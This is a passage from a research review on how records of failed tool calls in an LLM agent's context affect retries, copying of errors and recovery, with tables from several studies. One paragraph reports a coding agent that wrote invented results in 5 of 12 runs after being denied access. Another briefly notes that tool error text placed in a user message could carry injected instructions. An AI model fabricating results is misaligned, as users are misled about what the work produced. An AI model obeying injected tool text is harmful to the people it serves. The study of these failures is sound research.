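| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

The stronger models lost much less, and on another competition GPT-5 did slightly better with a wrong draft. These figures come from only 13 and 21 problems, with 16 attempts at each, so the small differences among the stronger models may not mean much. The weaker models' losses are too large and too consistent across eight sets of tasks to be chance.

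Both studies tested Qwen3-32B, but errors in its context led to new errors in only one of them, probably because the tasks differed. A model can compute a running total from the original words without looking at its old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues' prompt told the model to examine the draft, so it couldn't ignore the draft's errors. An agent is usually closer to the model in Cheng and colleagues' study, because it has to read its history to know what it has already done.

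The drafts also affected how the models reasoned. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues measured how many edits would turn one tree into another. After a model read a wrong draft, the trees of its solutions were closer to the draft's tree than when it worked without a draft. Warning the model that the draft was wrong didn't remove this similarity, and scores on most tasks stayed well below normal.

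When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own last answer, its accuracy declined from round to round, whereas taking the most common of several independent answers improved accuracy. Further training taught the model to start afresh whenever it judged a draft wrong. On AIME 2024 problems, this raised its score when given one wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%. The original model scored 51.9% with no draft. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

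The drafts came from a small group of open models, so many weren't written by the model reading them. They were also complete solutions to a problem that the model had to solve again from scratch. A failed tool call mid-task is much shorter than a complete solution, and the environment usually returns some information about what went wrong.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short code, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents this result as a reply to pessimism about compounding errors and long contexts. But a successful run like this contains few errors for the model to copy, so it is better evidence that a model can avoid errors over a long task than that it can recover from a history full of them.

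### The Cost of Failure

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Voyager's) reports the closest test of Ji's claim in an agent task. The researchers paused Qwen3-8B partway through household tasks in ALFWorld, changed the agent's history, and let it continue. The simulated house stayed in the same state and the agent had the same number of actions left, so any difference in success came from the changed history.

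In one set of runs, they inserted one, two or three failed actions with their error messages. The failed actions had no effect on the house. In another, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens, which shows how much harm extra text does on its own. Each figure below is a change in the success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original history:

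| Where in the run | Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| A quarter of the way | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| A quarter of the way | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| Halfway | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| Halfway | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| Halfway | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

In every comparison, failed actions lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. Their content therefore had a real but fairly small effect, which didn't clearly grow with the number of failures. The loss from added length did grow, and with three inserted turns, neutral text alone produced about two thirds of the total loss.

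Wang and colleagues repeated the tests at the earlier point three times and got almost the same results. After one insertion, for example, the average loss was 4.6 points (95% interval ±0.9) for a failure and 0.9 points (±0.6) for neutral text. The repeats used the same tasks, so these intervals don't show how much the results would change with other tasks.

They also deleted the agent's real failures. Removing the latest one raised success by 2.5 points at the earlier pause and 2.0 at the later one. Removing the latest two raised it by 20.0 and 13.6 points. These gains are harder to interpret because a deletion removes tokens as well as errors, and they did not run a matching deletion of neutral text. Two errors could also be deleted only from runs that had at least two, so the larger gains come from a different and probably more troubled set of runs. Deletion may help most when the agent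 is stuck in a loop, because it removes the record of that loop.

Still, the deletions are a more serious problem for Ji's position than the insertions. An inserted failure is an action the agent never chose, and it may contain no useful lesson. The deleted failures were the agent's own, and if they had been valuable as evidence, removing them should have lowered success. ALFWorld may be unusual because its typical reply to an impossible action, "Nothing happens," doesn't explain the error. Zhang and colleagues' search agents received error messages that tended to show what was wrong, and they failed more often to open pages when old errors were hidden.

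The experiment covers one model with 8 billion parameters in one simulated environment. Qwen3-8B completed only 31.4% of these tasks to begin with. In the natural runs Wang and colleagues analysed, it could write at most 256 tokens per turn, which leaves little room for working out why an action failed. The losses Cheng and colleagues measured were much smaller for the strongest models, so a current frontier agent could lose less. However, nobody in these studies has run the matched insertions on one.

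Wang and colleagues also report a much more dramatic set of numbers, which are only correlations. They define error token density as

error tokens ÷ all tokens in the history

where error tokens are those in failed actions and the messages they produced. In Qwen3-8B's natural runs, success was 40.1% when this density was zero and 6.7% when it was at least 0.4. Other models show a similar gap in ALFWorld. GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of tasks without an error and 33.3% of tasks with one, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 78.1% and 27.8%. But hard tasks cause more errors and are also harder to complete, and every failed action uses up one of a limited number of turns. The gap would exist even if the text of the errors did no harm.

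Their training results are similar. They rewarded models for completing tasks and gave a separate reward for making a high share of valid tool calls. Qwen3-8B's success rate in ALFWorld rose to 41.2%, compared with 31.2% after training on completion alone, and its average error density fell from 8.7% to 2.8%. Across six combinations of model and environment, those with the largest relative fall in error density also had the largest gain in success rate.

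That fits the idea that errors in the context do harm, but better agents make fewer errors anyway. A simpler version of the reward also raised success in all six combinations, yet error density rose in three of them. For the smaller model in ALFWorld, success rose from 17.8% to 20.9% while error density rose from 23.7% to 36.1%. Since the two can rise together, error density can't be the main thing determining success. The insertions and deletions are the part of the paper that bears on what a designer should show the agent.

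### Retries in the same context

If a failed attempt makes the next one worse, an agent that keeps retrying in the same context should do worse than one that starts over each time. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turns this into a formula. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Every later attempt has the failed one in its context and succeeds with a lower probability, p₁. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

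1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

With clean, independent restarts, p₁ equals p₀ and this becomes the earlier formula for restarts, 1 − (1 − p₀)^K.

Yang applies this to Verdent, a commercial coding agent whose makers reported solving 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt and 81.2% in three. If the attempts were independent, the three-attempt figure would be 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Yang attributes the 17.4-point shortfall to contamination. Setting the formula equal to 81.2% gives p₁ = 0.113, so a second attempt would succeed only about 11% of the time. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that a failed attempt makes each later step about seven times as likely to fail.

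The model was guaranteed to fit the data closely, with a reported error below 0.001, because Yang set its one free parameter, p₁, using the 81.2% figure, the only number it had to explain. Yang also infers from the phrase "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" that the attempts shared a context, but the phrase doesn't establish this.

Two other agents in the same paper show why the shortfall can't be read as contamination. Their retries were fresh and independent, with no failed attempt in view:

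| Agent | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 76.1% | 3 | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 5 | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 5 | 79.0% | 44.1% |

The shortfalls for USEagent and OpenHands are 37 and 35 points, about twice Verdent's. Some issues are harder than others, and an agent that fails a hard one will probably fail it again. The independence formula applies the average success rate to every issue. When the rates differ, the average of (1 − p)^K across issues is always larger than (1 − p)^K calculated from the average p, so the formula predicts too many successes.

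Differences in difficulty alone could explain Verdent's result. Suppose the agent can't solve 18.8% of the issues and solves each of the others with probability 0.937 on each attempt. One attempt then solves 76.1% of the issues, and three clean attempts solve 81.2%, without any failed attempt influencing another. Yang acknowledges that varying difficulty explains the other two agents' results and isn't part of the model, but doesn't apply the same explanation to Verdent.

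Yang's paper also proves that clearing the context before a retry always helps, but the proof assumes that a failed attempt lowers the chance of success. It doesn't show whether that is true of a particular agent. For Verdent, the model predicts that clean restarts would solve 21% more issues, bringing the total to 98.6%. The fresh retries of USEagent and OpenHands give no reason to expect a gain anywhere near that large. A proper test would retry each issue the agent had failed, both with and without the failed attempt in the context.

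### Recovering from the same kind of error twice

Natural runs also contain some evidence that a record of past errors can help. Duan and colleagues looked for cases in which an agent recovered from one error and then made another during the same run. They found 613 such pairs. In 200 of them the two errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 413 they were of different types:

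| | Same type | Different type |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recovered from the later error | 76.0% | 47.5% |
| When it recovered from both, the later recovery took no more steps | 79.4% | 52.5% |

For comparison, agents recovered from about 52% of all errors in the study. These figures suggest that an agent that has already fixed a mistake can reuse the fix, which is still in its history.

The study is observational, and the figures have another plausible explanation. Some types of error are easy to fix, and an agent that fixed one of them once would probably have fixed the next one anyway. Duan and colleagues didn't compare these cases with similar errors that had no recovery before them. They also paired each recovered error with every later one, so a single run with many errors contributes many pairs. An experiment like Wang and colleagues' could settle the question by pausing the agent just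 before the later error, deleting the earlier error and its fix from its history, and letting it continue.

The same data can be read less favourably. In all 200 same-type pairs, the agent repeated a kind of mistake it had already corrected, presumably with the correction still in its context. The record may have helped the agent recover, but it didn't prevent these repeats. These runs can't show how many other repeats the record prevented.

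Recovery also depends a lot on the model. Three of the four models in the study attempted the same desktop and browser tasks. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Recovering from only some of the errors in a run was of little use. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

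Duan and colleagues' results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' because they studied different histories. The failures inserted in ALFWorld left the agent with failed actions and no correction, while in Duan and colleagues' pairs, a failed action was followed by something that worked. A model that tends to copy its history therefore has a good example to copy only in Duan and colleagues' pairs.

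## Which part of a failure record does harm, and how to present it

Besides keeping or deleting a whole failure record, a harness can handle the failed action and the error message separately. It can describe the action without reproducing it, prevent the model from writing it again, or move the error to a more noticeable place in the conversation. If models mostly copy the action and the useful information is mostly in the error, handling them separately might keep the record's benefit and avoid most of its harm.

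### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested Ji's claim that a model is less likely to choose an action once it has read that the action failed. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the action and e the error. The corrective gain of the failure record is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, e)

A positive G means the record makes the model less likely to repeat the action, as Ji expects, and a negative G means it makes a repeat more likely. Gumaan uses natural logarithms, so G is measured in nats. If the record raises the probability of repeating the action from 2% to 10%, G = ln 0.02 − ln 0.10, or about −1.6 nats.

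To separate the two parts of the record, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, n, which acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. The total change in the log-probability of repeating the action, −G, is then the sum of two effects:

- **Wording:** log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C). This is the effect of having the text of the action in the context at all.
- **Marking as failed:** log π(a | C, a, e) − log π(a | C, a, n). This is the effect of learning that the action failed, and it should be negative in a model that makes good use of errors.

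Gumaan measured both effects in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which are tiny compared with the models in commercial agents. The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools, and some also repaired short Python programs. Gumaan created each failing call by altering a correct one, so that every model faced the same mistakes. One altered call gave a date as "September 19, 2026" where the tool required 2026-09-19, almost the same mistake the booking agent made.

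In the office tasks, G was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 nats, or about −1 nat per token of the call. Gumaan also calculated the probability of the failed call relative to three alternatives, one of them correct. This probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. For the smallest model it rose from 0.14 to 0.88, and for Llama-3.2-1B, the least affected, from 0.01 to 0.25. The models' most probable output was never an exact copy of the failed call before the failure, but it was in 19% of cases afterward.

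The wording accounted for 83% of this effect. Marking the call as failed also made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because the error messages named the tool and its arguments again. In the programming tasks, the error message pushed the models away from the failed code, but the wording pushed them toward copying it, and that effect was typically about 60 times as large.

Several variations also suggest that the model copies the failed call from the record. Shortening the error or adding detail made no measurable difference, even when the longer version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call inside the error raised the log-probability of repeating it by 0.7 nats, and having the same call fail twice raised it by 3.3. When the record showed a similar call failing instead, the original call's log-probability was 13.7 nats lower than under the standard record,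 so most of the effect depended on the call's particular text. Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the two calls share most of their words, but it increased the failed call's likelihood far more.

Better error messages do help in some systems. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment in which one model repaired 36 of 50 tasks when the feedback listed the allowed alternatives, up from 14. It also cites a study of database queries in which raw errors worked about as well as more detailed feedback. How much a better message helps seems to depend on the model and the task, and Gumaan's result may apply only to models too small to use better messages.

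### Four remedies

If the wording does most of the harm, removing or blocking it should reduce repetition, while an instruction that leaves it in place should not. Gumaan tested four remedies by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks, with up to six steps for each:

- **Description.** The harness replaces the failed call and its error with a short line that names the tool and the kind of mistake. The harness fills in a template, so this takes no extra model call.
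- **Ban.** The record stays in the context, but the decoder, the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, blocks the last token of any call that has already failed. The model can still write a corrected call that starts the same way.
- **Instruction.** The record stays, and the system prompt tells the model not to repeat a failed call.
- **Clean restart.** The harness deletes the failed call and its error, keeps the earlier successful steps, and lets the model try again.

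| Treatment | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Clean restart | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The clean restart multiplied exact repeats of failed calls by 2.6. The agent always took its most probable output, so deleting the failure restored the context that had produced the failed call, and the agent made the same call again. The figures are consistent with all 16 unsolved tasks ending in a loop. Clean attempts are identical with this kind of decoding, so more of them don't help. Yang's recommendation to clear the context before every retry assumes that they are independent. Random sampling would make the attempts differ, so Gumaan limits the conclusion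 to agents that always take their most probable output.

This result differs from the earlier measurement because the failed calls came from a different source. In the first experiment, Gumaan wrote calls that the models would seldom have chosen unprompted, so the models were least likely to write them when the context contained no failure. In the second, each failed call was the model's own first choice, so a clean context was the one most likely to produce it. A designer who wants to use clean restarts should therefore also change something else, such as the sampling temperature or the instructions. Deleting failures raised success in the ALFWorld tests in *The Cost of Failure*, so it isn't always harmful.

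None of the treatments that reduced repetition clearly helped the agent finish its tasks. Compared with the standard record, the agent solved two fewer tasks with the description and the same number with the ban. In one run with the ban, it kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which made each call different without improving it. About 18% of the agent's actions were prose where the harness needed a call, and changing how failures are recorded wouldn't fix that. The agent solved four more tasks with the instruction, but the instruction didn't reliably reduce repeats, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why it helped. The study used one very small model and 24 tasks, and the clean-restart loops are the only result here that is both large and easy to explain.

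A larger experiment with coding agents also found that changing an agent's behaviour doesn't necessarily help it complete its task. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, built software that detects failed or repetitive calls and adds a reminder to the latest result. They ran three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks, with four kinds of assistance and without any, for 1,350 runs. Depending on the setting, agents changed their approach after 62% to 91% of the justified warnings about a long unproductive stretch. Short reminders had the highest overall response rate, ahead of more elaborate advice. But the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. Some would probably have changed their approach without a warning, and a new approach can also be wrong.

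Still, agents that respond to errors succeed more often. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines runs of command-line coding agents and reports that error signals appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible. These are correlations, and simple errors are easier both to respond to and to fix. But they suggest that many agents don't use the evidence in their context, which is a reason to look at how the harness presents it.

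### Five ways to deliver the same error

Woo and colleagues studied how to present failure records to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The right response depends on the kind of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, such as an overloaded server, and correct the call after a fixable one, such as an empty field. If the service denies access, the agent should stop and tell the user.

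They wrote one sentence of guidance for each kind. For a temporary failure it ends, "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." They also wrote a note that restates the failed call, its arguments and the error. The harness can deliver these texts in different places:

| Form | Failed call and error | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Original history | Kept | Nothing |
| Guidance with the error | Kept | The guidance, at the end of the error message |
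| Failure removed, request extended | Removed | The note and guidance, normally at the end of the user's request |
| Failure kept, new turn | Kept | The note and guidance, in a new user message after the failure |
| Failure removed, new turn | Removed | The note and guidance, in a new user message |

The harness writes the "user message" in the last two forms and labels it as the user's. The forms that remove the failure still contain the call's name and arguments, because the note repeats them. Gumaan's description leaves the arguments out, so this experiment doesn't show whether such a description would help larger models.

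A first round with six models tested the note and the guidance separately. With the original history, five of the six retried too rarely, the opposite problem from Gumaan's models. After a temporary failure, when repeating the call was correct, they did so at most 37% of the time, and one never did. Replacing the failure with a note, even without guidance, raised the retry rate to at least 95%. But it also made two models less likely to stop calling when they should have. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct stopping fell from 100% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B's from 100% to 60%. Adding the guidance brought both back to 100%.

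Llama-3.1-8B, however, never stopped correctly when the note replaced the failure. Even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" had no effect in 60 attempts. When Woo and colleagues kept the failed exchange and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 attempts.

In the second round, which compared all five forms on new scenarios, a much larger Llama model had a similar fault. After an error it couldn't fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the original history. That fell to 2% when the harness removed the failure and extended the request, but was 100% when the harness kept the failure and added a new turn. Llama-3.1-8B never stopped correctly when it had the new turn without the failed exchange. For these models, seeing the record of their own failed call apparently helped them stop, and a written account of the same facts couldn't replace it.

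Keeping the failure and adding a turn did better than removing the failure and extending the request, by an average of 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones across all three kinds of error. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. For most models, then, it hardly mattered whether the failed exchange stayed in the context, as long as the note was there. This evidence supports neither keeping failures nor removing them as a general rule, although removing them risks a severe fault in some models.

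The scenarios were short and artificial, and the guidance told the models what to do, so high scores show that they followed instructions, not that they diagnosed the error. Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions, where more of the earlier history might matter. Each of the two models tested responded correctly in under 25% of these cases with the original history, but in more than 55% when the harness kept the failure and added a turn. This approach beat removing the failure by 12.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 4.4 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only the 12.2-point difference was statistically significant, and under a stricter scoring rule that rejected responses with additional calls, it shrank to 6.7 points and was no longer significant.

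### From the next action to the finished task

Woo and colleagues then built the form that keeps the failure and adds a turn into an inference engine, the software that runs a model and converts each conversation into the text it reads. The engine had to recognize and classify errors on its own, from their wording and from any flags set by the agent's software. They tried it on two benchmarks, ToolMaze and Loud/Quiet, which plant tool failures in agents' tasks:

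| Benchmark and measure | Change, 7–8B models | Change, 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, pass rate on explicit errors | +14.2 points | +10.5 points |
| Loud/Quiet, match with the correct final state on explicit errors | −1.1 points | +0.5 points |

The Loud/Quiet results are indistinguishable from zero. Loud/Quiet scores the outcome of a whole multi-turn task, so one better action after an error may not change the result. ToolMaze is more favourable to this kind of help. It passes a run with a temporary fault only if the model itself retries the failed tool. It passes a run with a permanent fault if the model stops, whether or not the task is done. Most of the smaller models' gain came from temporary faults, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%.

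The engine gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, none for 66%, and the wrong guidance for the other 4%, where it treated permanent errors as temporary. When Woo and colleagues instead gave the agent's own software the exact type of each planted fault and let it add the guidance to the error message, the pass rate was another 17 to 19 points higher. Guidance in the error message had been less effective in their earlier tests, so accurate information about the error probably mattered more here than where the guidance appeared.

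In a small test with a real coding agent, better presentation also made the agent more honest about failure. The agent needed data from a service that refused access. With the new form of error delivery, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no result file. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5. The test covered only six tasks and two models, so the exact rates mean little, but inventing data is much worse than wasting a few calls.

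### The role in which an error appears

A conversation labels each piece of text with a role, such as the user's message, a tool's result or the model's own thought. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label alone changes how a model treats an error. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they presented the same statement as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

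With 30 problems per test, an outside label significantly raised this rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, by 23 to 93 percentage points for the best label. Three commercial models took the arithmetic test:

| Model | Error only in its own thought | Also as a user message | Also as a tool result | Also as a memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
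| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 73% | 67% | 90% |

To check whether repetition explained part of the gain, Chen and colleagues repeated the statement inside another thought, and the rate rose by only 7 points. They attribute the difference to training, which teaches models to respond to claims from users and tools but gives them little practice in rejecting claims in their own thoughts. This fits Woo and colleagues' finding that many models act on an error more reliably when it appears in a user message.

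But the models often found the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so changing the label made little difference to the accuracy of their final answers. Chen and colleagues also chose only problems where the model had missed the planted error before being asked for an audit, so ordinary failure rates would be lower. Models that already found most errors gained little, and DeepSeek-R1 caught every one under every label. The experiment covers reasoning mistakes, not failed tool calls, whose errors already arrive under a tool label.

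An outside label can also give a false statement too much authority. When a planted error was labeled as memory, one model adopted it 3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised this to 70%. Moving a tool's error text into a user message creates a related risk, because whoever controls the tool could put instructions in the error.

### Presenting the booking error

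A description in Gumaan's style would tell the booking agent that its call failed because an argument was badly formatted. This omits the rejected date, but also the instruction to use YYYY-MM-DD, so the harness should add the required format. The agent doesn't need to see 05/03/2027 again, because the user's request still gives the date as 5 March 2027. If the airline had instead rejected a mistyped passport number, the agent would need to see its failed call to compare the number it sent with the original.

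A ban would block the exact call with 05/03/2027, but the model could still send 5/3/2027. Woo and colleagues' preferred form would keep the failed call and add a user message that repeats the call and the error, with an instruction to correct the value. This puts the wrong date in the context at least twice, which Gumaan's results suggest is a mistake for a very small model. Most of the larger models Woo and colleagues tested did about as well with the second copy as without it.

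Other booking errors need different guidance. If the service times out, the first call may still have gone through, and retrying could leave the user with two seats. Woo and colleagues recommend encouraging retries only when a repeated call is harmless or the system can detect duplicates. If the flight has sold out, retrying won't help, but the agent shouldn't give up, because the user asked for the cheapest direct flight and another direct flight may be available. The software that writes the guidance therefore needs some information about the task as well as the error message.

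### How far the results carry to frontier models

Gumaan's main result does not carry over to medium-sized models. Corrective gain in Woo and colleagues' models averaged +0.45 nats per token for the smaller ones and +0.52 for the larger ones, compared with about −1 in Gumaan's tests. A failure record made a repeat more likely in only about 12% of their cases. The two studies used different tasks and failed calls, so model size may not fully explain the difference, but Gumaan also found a weaker effect in the larger models of each family. A line Gumaan fitted to the six models reaches zero at 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on it because leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

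A positive gain isn't always good. Some of Woo and colleagues' scenarios involve temporary failures, after which the agent should repeat the call, but most of the models they tested were too reluctant to do so. The harness may help a capable model more by explaining when to retry than by hiding the failed call.

Commercial models do get stuck, though, even with their failures in view. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, describes a run in which GLM-5 made the same invalid call 137 times, although it received an error message about the missing target each time. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a 179-step run with 27 empty terminal commands in a row. These are extreme cases and don't show how often such loops happen, but they occurred in models at every capability level tested.

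*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an agent made the same call with the same arguments at least twice in a task. On a set of combined HotpotQA questions, this happened in 45.5% of tasks with Gemini-3-Flash and 39.5% with GPT-5-mini when the agent chose one action at a time. It happened in under 1% with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B, so newer or stronger models aren't necessarily less repetitive.

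When the agent instead planned all its calls in advance, and made a new plan only after a failure, the rates fell to 5.9% for Gemini-3-Flash and 6.3% for GPT-5-mini. When replanning, the model can read the same history as a step-by-step agent, but the harness prompts it for a complete new plan instead of the next call. Otani and colleagues suspect that this leads it to reconsider its approach. An agent that chooses each action separately also has more opportunities to repeat itself. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was almost the same either way, at 60.5% with full plans and 59.3% without, so many of its repeats probably did little harm beyond adding extra calls. On another set of questions, Gemini-3-Flash scored 84.5% with full plans and 69.1% without.

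None of this shows that the failure record caused the repeats, because neither study compared runs with and without it. The best evidence that frontier models resist copying comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found only small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in their tests of failed drafts. But they tested those two models only on mathematics problems, not on rejected tool calls.

A researcher could test this directly by pausing a frontier agent just after a failed call, then letting it continue several times each from the original record, from a description without the call, and from the original record with a note in a new turn. The researcher could count repeated calls and finished tasks from the agent's output alone, but measuring corrective gain requires the probability of a specific text, which providers of commercial models usually don't reveal. An operator would have to repeat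 the test after changing models. With the original history, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly 95% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family, did so 2% of the time in a very similar test.

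## What survives when an optimizer condenses past runs

An outer optimizer helps an agent only if it finds the useful information in the traces and the agent acts on what the optimizer writes. Suppose the booking agent sends its wrong date at step 30. If the optimizer reads only the first ten steps, it won't add the date format to the agent's instructions. If it sees the error but condenses it to "check inputs carefully", the agent will probably send the wrong date anyway.

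### How much of each run to read

Nie and colleagues tested the credit horizon, the number of steps the optimizer sees from each run, on programs that play Atari games. Each program was a set of Python functions that read the positions of objects on the screen and chose a move, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrote the functions. One version of the optimizer made a change after every move and its immediate reward. The other received more steps before each change: 400 in Pong, 300 in Breakout, 25 in Space Invaders and 100 in the other five games.

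The longer horizon produced better programs in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while the single step did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest, possibly because shooting and dodging in Space Invaders pay off only later, while Freeway gives useful feedback at once. Nie and colleagues list the same number of updates for both versions, so in Freeway the optimizer that saw about 30 moves produced better play than the one that saw about 3,000. Besides the trace, the optimizer received written advice with each score, such as to improve the paddle's position.

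The number of runs per update matters too. In another experiment, the optimizer revised a prompt and a short answer-reading function for eight kinds of hard language question, using one, three or five examples at a time. Accuracy on new questions went up and down with no common pattern:

| Task | 1 example per update | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie recommendation | 88.9% | 68.3% | 81.0% |
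| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 38.9% | 20.0% |
| Causal understanding | 37.5% | 40.8% | 53.1% |

One example per update was best on three of the eight tasks, three examples on another three, and five on two. With larger batches, performance often improved faster at first and then levelled off. But every setting had 15 updates, so the optimizer with the largest batches read five times as many examples as the one with the smallest. The best batch size also depended on the software. On causal understanding, the prompt-optimization framework DSPy did best with one example and worst with five, the reverse of the result in the table. Each average comes from three trials, with standard errors of up to 15 points, so some of the rankings are probably noise.

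### Dividing a fixed budget

Nie and colleagues then varied the horizon and the batch size together. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness of an agent that works in a computer terminal, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agent. The starting harness was either a single file or four modules. The table shows how many of 15 test tasks from TBLite, a set of terminal tasks, each final harness solved:

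| Starting harness | Tasks per update | First 10% of the setting range (10% of each trace) | 50% of each trace | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single file | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Single file | 5 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Single file | 35 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Four modules | 1 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Four modules | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Four modules | 35 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The harness that solved 12 tasks stands out, but each figure comes from one attempt at 15 tasks, so one task changes the score by 0.067. The result for a harness that solves half of all such tasks would vary by about two tasks by chance alone, and the best of 18 results probably benefited from luck. On 15 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder benchmark, the same harness solved four, while the best harness solved six.

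Reading the traces did not clearly improve the four-module harness on average. The harness solved 9 of the 15 TBLite tasks before any optimization. Of its nine optimized versions, one solved 10, four solved 9 and four solved fewer. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, three of the nine beat the original and two did worse.

Whole traces also run into a limit. With all 35 tasks and complete traces, the optimizer's input would have been about 1.1 million tokens, more than the model could read. Nie and colleagues approximate the size of that input as

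C ≈ c_code + B × (c_task + c_step × L)

where c_code is the size of the harness code, B is the number of tasks, c_task is the fixed cost of including a task (mainly its instructions), c_step is the cost of one step and L is the credit horizon. For a given C, longer traces leave room for fewer tasks.

Eight steps worked well on TBLite, where including a task cost about as much as 12 steps. Nie and colleagues turned this into a rule:

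L ≈ ⅔ × c_task / c_step

In an invented example, the code takes 5,000 tokens and each task takes 3,000 plus 250 per step. The ratio of 3,000 to 250 is 12, so L is 8, and each task takes 3,000 + 8 × 250 = 5,000 tokens in total. A budget of 65,000 tokens then has room for 12 tasks. With 44 steps per task, only four would fit. Under this rule, the trace takes 40% of each task's tokens whatever the budget, so a larger budget allows more tasks but not longer traces.

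The two-thirds figure was fitted to one set of results and has no theory behind it, so it needs checking against other results. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the ratio was about 76 and the rule gave 51 steps. Nie and colleagues tried three combinations of B and L at each of five budgets. At every budget, the combination closest to the rule scored within 0.008 of the best, a gap of less than half a task out of 53. On average it fell 0.003 short of the best, compared with 0.029 for the longest horizon and 0.031 for the largest batch.

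The rule worked less well when fitted on DeepSWE and applied to TBLite. At a budget of 65,000 tokens, it gave a horizon of eight steps, which scored 0.441, while a horizon of 31 steps scored 0.626. Across both benchmarks, the longest horizon scored highest at only 2 of 10 budgets. This is decent evidence against showing the optimizer as much of each run as possible, but the differences on DeepSWE are small enough that any moderate horizon would be a reasonable choice.

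Nie and colleagues think this sensitivity explains why only 9% of the agent systems in the survey they cite used automated optimization. Several popular libraries include an optimizer, but engineers still have to choose the starting code, the horizon and the batch size, usually by guesswork, and a choice that suits one task can fail on the next. In one contest on the data-science site Kaggle, the best pipeline that began as several functions beat 86.6% of submissions, compared with 72.7% for one that began as a single function. In another contest, the single function did better, with 75.6% against 54.6%. These experiments show that the choices matter, but Nie and colleagues didn't ask engineers why they avoid automation. Cost, or reluctance to let a model rewrite a working product, could also explain the low figure.

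### Scores, summaries and traces

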